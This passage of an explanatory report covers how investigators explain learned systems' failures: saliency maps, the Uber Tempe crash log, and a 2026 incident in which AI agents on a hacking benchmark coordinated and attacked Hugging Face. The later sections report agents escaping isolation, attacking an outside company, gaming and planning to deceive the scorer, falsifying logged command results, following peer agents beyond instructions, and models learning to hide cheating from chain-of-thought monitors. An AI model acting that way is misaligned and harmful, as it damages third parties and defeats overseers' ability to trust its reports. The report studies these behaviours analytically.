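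To choose among these explanations, investigators would need the reward settings, the training records and the simulator. They could then change one thing, retrain the policy and see whether the habit disappeared. They would have to repeat this several times, because training involves chance and the same settings can produce different policies. Each run can take up to a month, so this is much slower than a replay.

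### Maps of influential inputs

Testing every input by hand is impractical when a network has dozens of them or takes in a whole image. Engineers instead use programs that estimate how much each input influenced an output and display the estimates as a map, often called a saliency map. A common method is to calculate how much a very small change in each input would change the output.

The invented policy shows how this can mislead. A slight increase in the aim error or the distance lowers the score, so the map marks both as influential. A slight change in the closing speed has no effect, because 16 is far above the cap of 4. The map therefore marks closing speed as having no influence, even though it was the one input whose change reversed the action in the counterfactual test.

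In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image-recognition networks with random ones. Some popular saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have explained what the networks had learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested saliency maps of game-playing policies by altering the games. They concluded that the maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. An investigator can use a map to decide which inputs to test first, but a map alone is poor evidence of a cause.

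### Whether anyone can inspect learned code

Bruce Nagy, a research engineer at the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, and Scot Miller, a former Navy pilot at the Naval Postgraduate School, doubt that reviewers can check such software adequately before it enters service. The military's safety standard requires a close review of the code behind any function it rates as critical. In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021), Nagy and Miller consider such a review impractical for machine learning because the mathematics is so complex.

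Each of the three flying policies in Lockheed's 2020 agent had 12,288 neurons in a single hidden layer and more than 40 inputs, which makes at least half a million weights. A reviewer could spend an afternoon reading the whole program that multiplies these weights and learn almost nothing about when the aircraft will attack. The reward formulas used in training are short and much more informative, as the missing reward at close range shows, but a review limited to the code on the aircraft would not include them.

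Nagy and Miller propose giving an operator more control over the learned function, for example by letting them see its results, change its inputs or cancel its action. The function would then no longer count as critical, so the standard would not require the code review. They admit that this does not completely solve the problem, and that approval is meaningless if the operator lacks the knowledge to judge the software's answer.

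That weakness is serious because adding an operator lowers the function's rating at once, but makes the weapon safer only if the operator can recognise an error in time, which Patriot's crews did not do in 2003. The proposal suits a slow task such as planning a route, where someone can check the route before anything moves, but not a policy that issues 50 commands a second. A safety pilot can take over from such a policy but cannot approve each command.

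Nagy and Miller also advise against updating training data on weapons already deployed, because the Navy does not yet understand that process well enough. Lockheed's engineers updated the X-62A within hours, but it was a test aircraft with a safety pilot aboard.

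## Investigations with a learned system's records: Tempe 2018 and Hugging Face 2026

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's servers. Neither case is military, but this report includes them because investigators had unusually detailed records of learned systems and published much of what they found. Nothing comparable is public about the X-62A.

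### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo sport utility vehicle hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with an automated driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. A test operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

Uber gave accident investigators at the NTSB the system's recordings and played back the sensor data. The board's separate 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the car's automation. The log below comes from the board's main report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In the log, "Other" means an unknown object, and all the labels after the first came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

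| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
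| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had been losing a little speed since 1.5 seconds before impact because it was slowing for a right turn on its planned route, not because it was reacting to Herzberg.

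### Why the car expected her to stay out of its way

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on the object's label. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the past positions and treated the object as new.

For example, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 56 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, so two positions recorded 0.4 seconds apart are enough to show that she is crossing the road. With only one position, the software cannot calculate a speed or a direction. Each time the system changed Herzberg's label, it had only one position to work from again. Until the final change, 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted each time that she would stay where she was. At the final change, it labelled her a bicycle and predicted that the bicycle would travel in the car's lane.

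At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the system to use past positions again, but the system still wrongly predicted movement along the left lane. Its default prediction was that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the traffic, and it had at most a few tenths of a second of history with which to correct this.

The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, and a correct label might have been enough to save her. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing, but it could use their speed to predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

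### The one-second delay

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system was to check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it was to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow down gradually.

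The logged speeds suggest that the limit on how quickly braking could increase mattered more than the delay. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the cap from zero would therefore have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left.

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking then, within both limits, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20. With that setting and no delay, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which is much more survivable.

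The Volvo's own emergency braking could probably have prevented the collision or reduced the impact speed, but Uber had switched it off while Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

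Those simulations assumed perfect sensors. The last three results also imply that the car slowed by more than 30 mph, although the NTSB says the system can slow it by at most 28 mph for pedestrians and 30 mph for cyclists. Better support comes from a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

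Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But the engineers had changed several things by then, and they knew which accident the software had to avoid. A better counterfactual test would keep the original classifications and change only the rule that discarded past positions.

### What the log could not explain

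Investigators can use the log to trace how the labels led to the wrong predictions and then to late braking, but not to explain why the system assigned those labels. Engineers had written the rules for goals, history and braking, so investigators could check each of them against the recording. The labels came from perception software that had learned to recognise objects, and investigators had only its output.

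One sentence in the report says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the report describes crosswalks as affecting the goal the software gave a pedestrian, not its ability to recognise one, so the first explanation probably confuses the label with the predicted path. The analysis says only that identifying objects is "a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system).

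The training data may also have included few people pushing bicycles, or the software may have struggled to distinguish a person from a bicycle seen from the side. Some of the changes may have come from a written rule, since the system gave priority to certain sensors and to more recent detections. Replaying the stored data through the same software, one sensor at a time, would help investigators tell these explanations apart. As with the neural-network pilots, they would also need the training data to find out where a wrong label came from.

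In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the recording, so a driver might have seen her sooner.

### The operator and the company

The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone records showed that she had been streaming a television programme. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

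It also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little to counter their complacency. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. Arizona's transportation department had not adequately overseen the tests.

The finding about the operator is well supported, but whether it belongs first is questionable. Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its own training covered people crossing away from crosswalks.

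Uber therefore relied on one person to catch a foreseeable error and gave her no warning when it occurred. Similarly, in the Baltimore test, a drone boat's observers became distracted after the testers had switched off its collision avoidance. The statement of probable cause should have included the software's design alongside the operator's inattention.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

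Most of the evidence in the second case is text. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands) on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages, and many of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records at its offices for six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

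The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it acts.

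### How the investigators inferred motive

An agent's motive here is the goal that best explains what it wrote and did. The investigators selected 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, then had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and tag every reason each agent wrote for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
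| Solutions to a task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the automatic program that would grade the agents' work. Most agents were tagged with both of the first two reasons, so the investigators also had the model label each agent with one main motive. It labelled about 60 percent as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 percent as mainly trying to find solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators warned that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail.

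Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim had been to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Evidence besides the percentages supports this. Flaws in the test made many agents' tasks impossible to complete as instructed. Agents had already worked out answers that the scorer would accept, but they expected it to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. Knowing how the scorer worked might have helped them solve that problem, but more answers would not have.

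As the investigators understood it, the scorer did not read transcripts at all. The agents had apparently taken the idea that it did from a published description of the test, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Their mistaken belief was evident only in what they wrote. An investigator with only a list of commands would have seen agents breaking into a company that stored data about such tests, and would naturally have assumed that they wanted the answers.

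Even so, many agents had no clear account of how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and joined in the hope of finding something useful. One noted that the attack was outside its instructions, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It is unclear whether that agent would have joined without the others' example.

### Limits the investigators reported

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model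 had deliberately misled them.

In about 7 percent of transcripts, agents had altered the recorded result of at least one command. The investigators discovered this only after their first search for deception had missed it. Every alteration they found was a small and obvious test, but a more careful one would have been harder to detect.

The times of individual actions were missing, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The method is accurate enough to put the main stages of the attack in order, but not to establish which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

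The selection of records also mattered. On their second visit, the investigators were still working with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. These contained less than a third of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent each one. Such a check is valuable in any inquiry where a company chooses the evidence about its own product.

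OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30 direct quotations. The investigators said the public report left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The inquiry's most important omission was how the agents had learned to behave this way. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that their training had rewarded or taught cooperation with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily, but the outside team could not pursue this. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its cause. METR thinks such an inquiry could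 take weeks or months.

### Whether a chain of thought reveals the cause

A transcript can prove that an agent wrote a reason, but not that the reason produced the action. To test whether it did, researchers have to know, independently of the model's text, what influenced the action, and then check whether the text mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought acknowledge what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 percent. The researchers also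 trained models in six settings where a flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought, and 60 percent when it saw only the actions.

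The difficulty of the task may explain much of the difference. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but it usually has to work through a complicated plan in text. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) supports this explanation. When METR repeated the hint experiment with hints that took real work to use, the models' text nearly always showed that work. The Hugging Face attack took days of planning, so its transcripts are probably more informative than answers to multiple-choice questions.

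Models also seem to be poor at disguising their reasoning on request. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) describes a test in which models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this in 2.7 percent of cases, compared with 61.9 percent when the instruction applied to its final answer. The agents in the Hugging Face case wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and a search of all the transcripts found none in which an agent planned to falsify its own chain of thought.

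But training can remove this advantage. When Baker's team penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning them. The advantage may also shrink from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Investigators therefore cannot assume that a result from an older model applies to the one they are examining.

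### When silence counts as evidence

These experiments matter most when an investigator finds no mention of a suspected influence. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the influence was at work, and that the model never mentions an influence that was absent. If the model discloses real influences at a rate *r*, the chance that the influence was at work despite the silence is:

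(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25 percent, the answer is 0.75 / 1.75, or 43 percent, so the silence has hardly changed the estimate. If the rate were 95 percent, the answer would be about 5 percent, and the investigator could reasonably drop the suspicion. How much weight the silence deserves depends on this rate, which has to be measured for the model and the kind of task involved.

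A reason that does appear in the text is better evidence, especially if it includes details that investigators can check. The agents' belief about the scorer is fairly well supported, because they spent days on work that made sense only if the belief was sincere. But 97 agents giving the same reason are not independent witnesses, because nearly all the attackers were copies of one model. If that model tends to omit certain influences or write plausible justifications, the copies will too.

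A counterfactual test would provide stronger evidence. Investigators could restart some agents from just before they joined the attack and tell half of them, truthfully, that the scorer would not read their transcripts. If those agents did not join the attack and the others did, the belief that the scorer would read the transcripts was a cause. Removing the other agents' messages could similarly show whether their example mattered. Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI could still run them if it restored the model in an isolated system.
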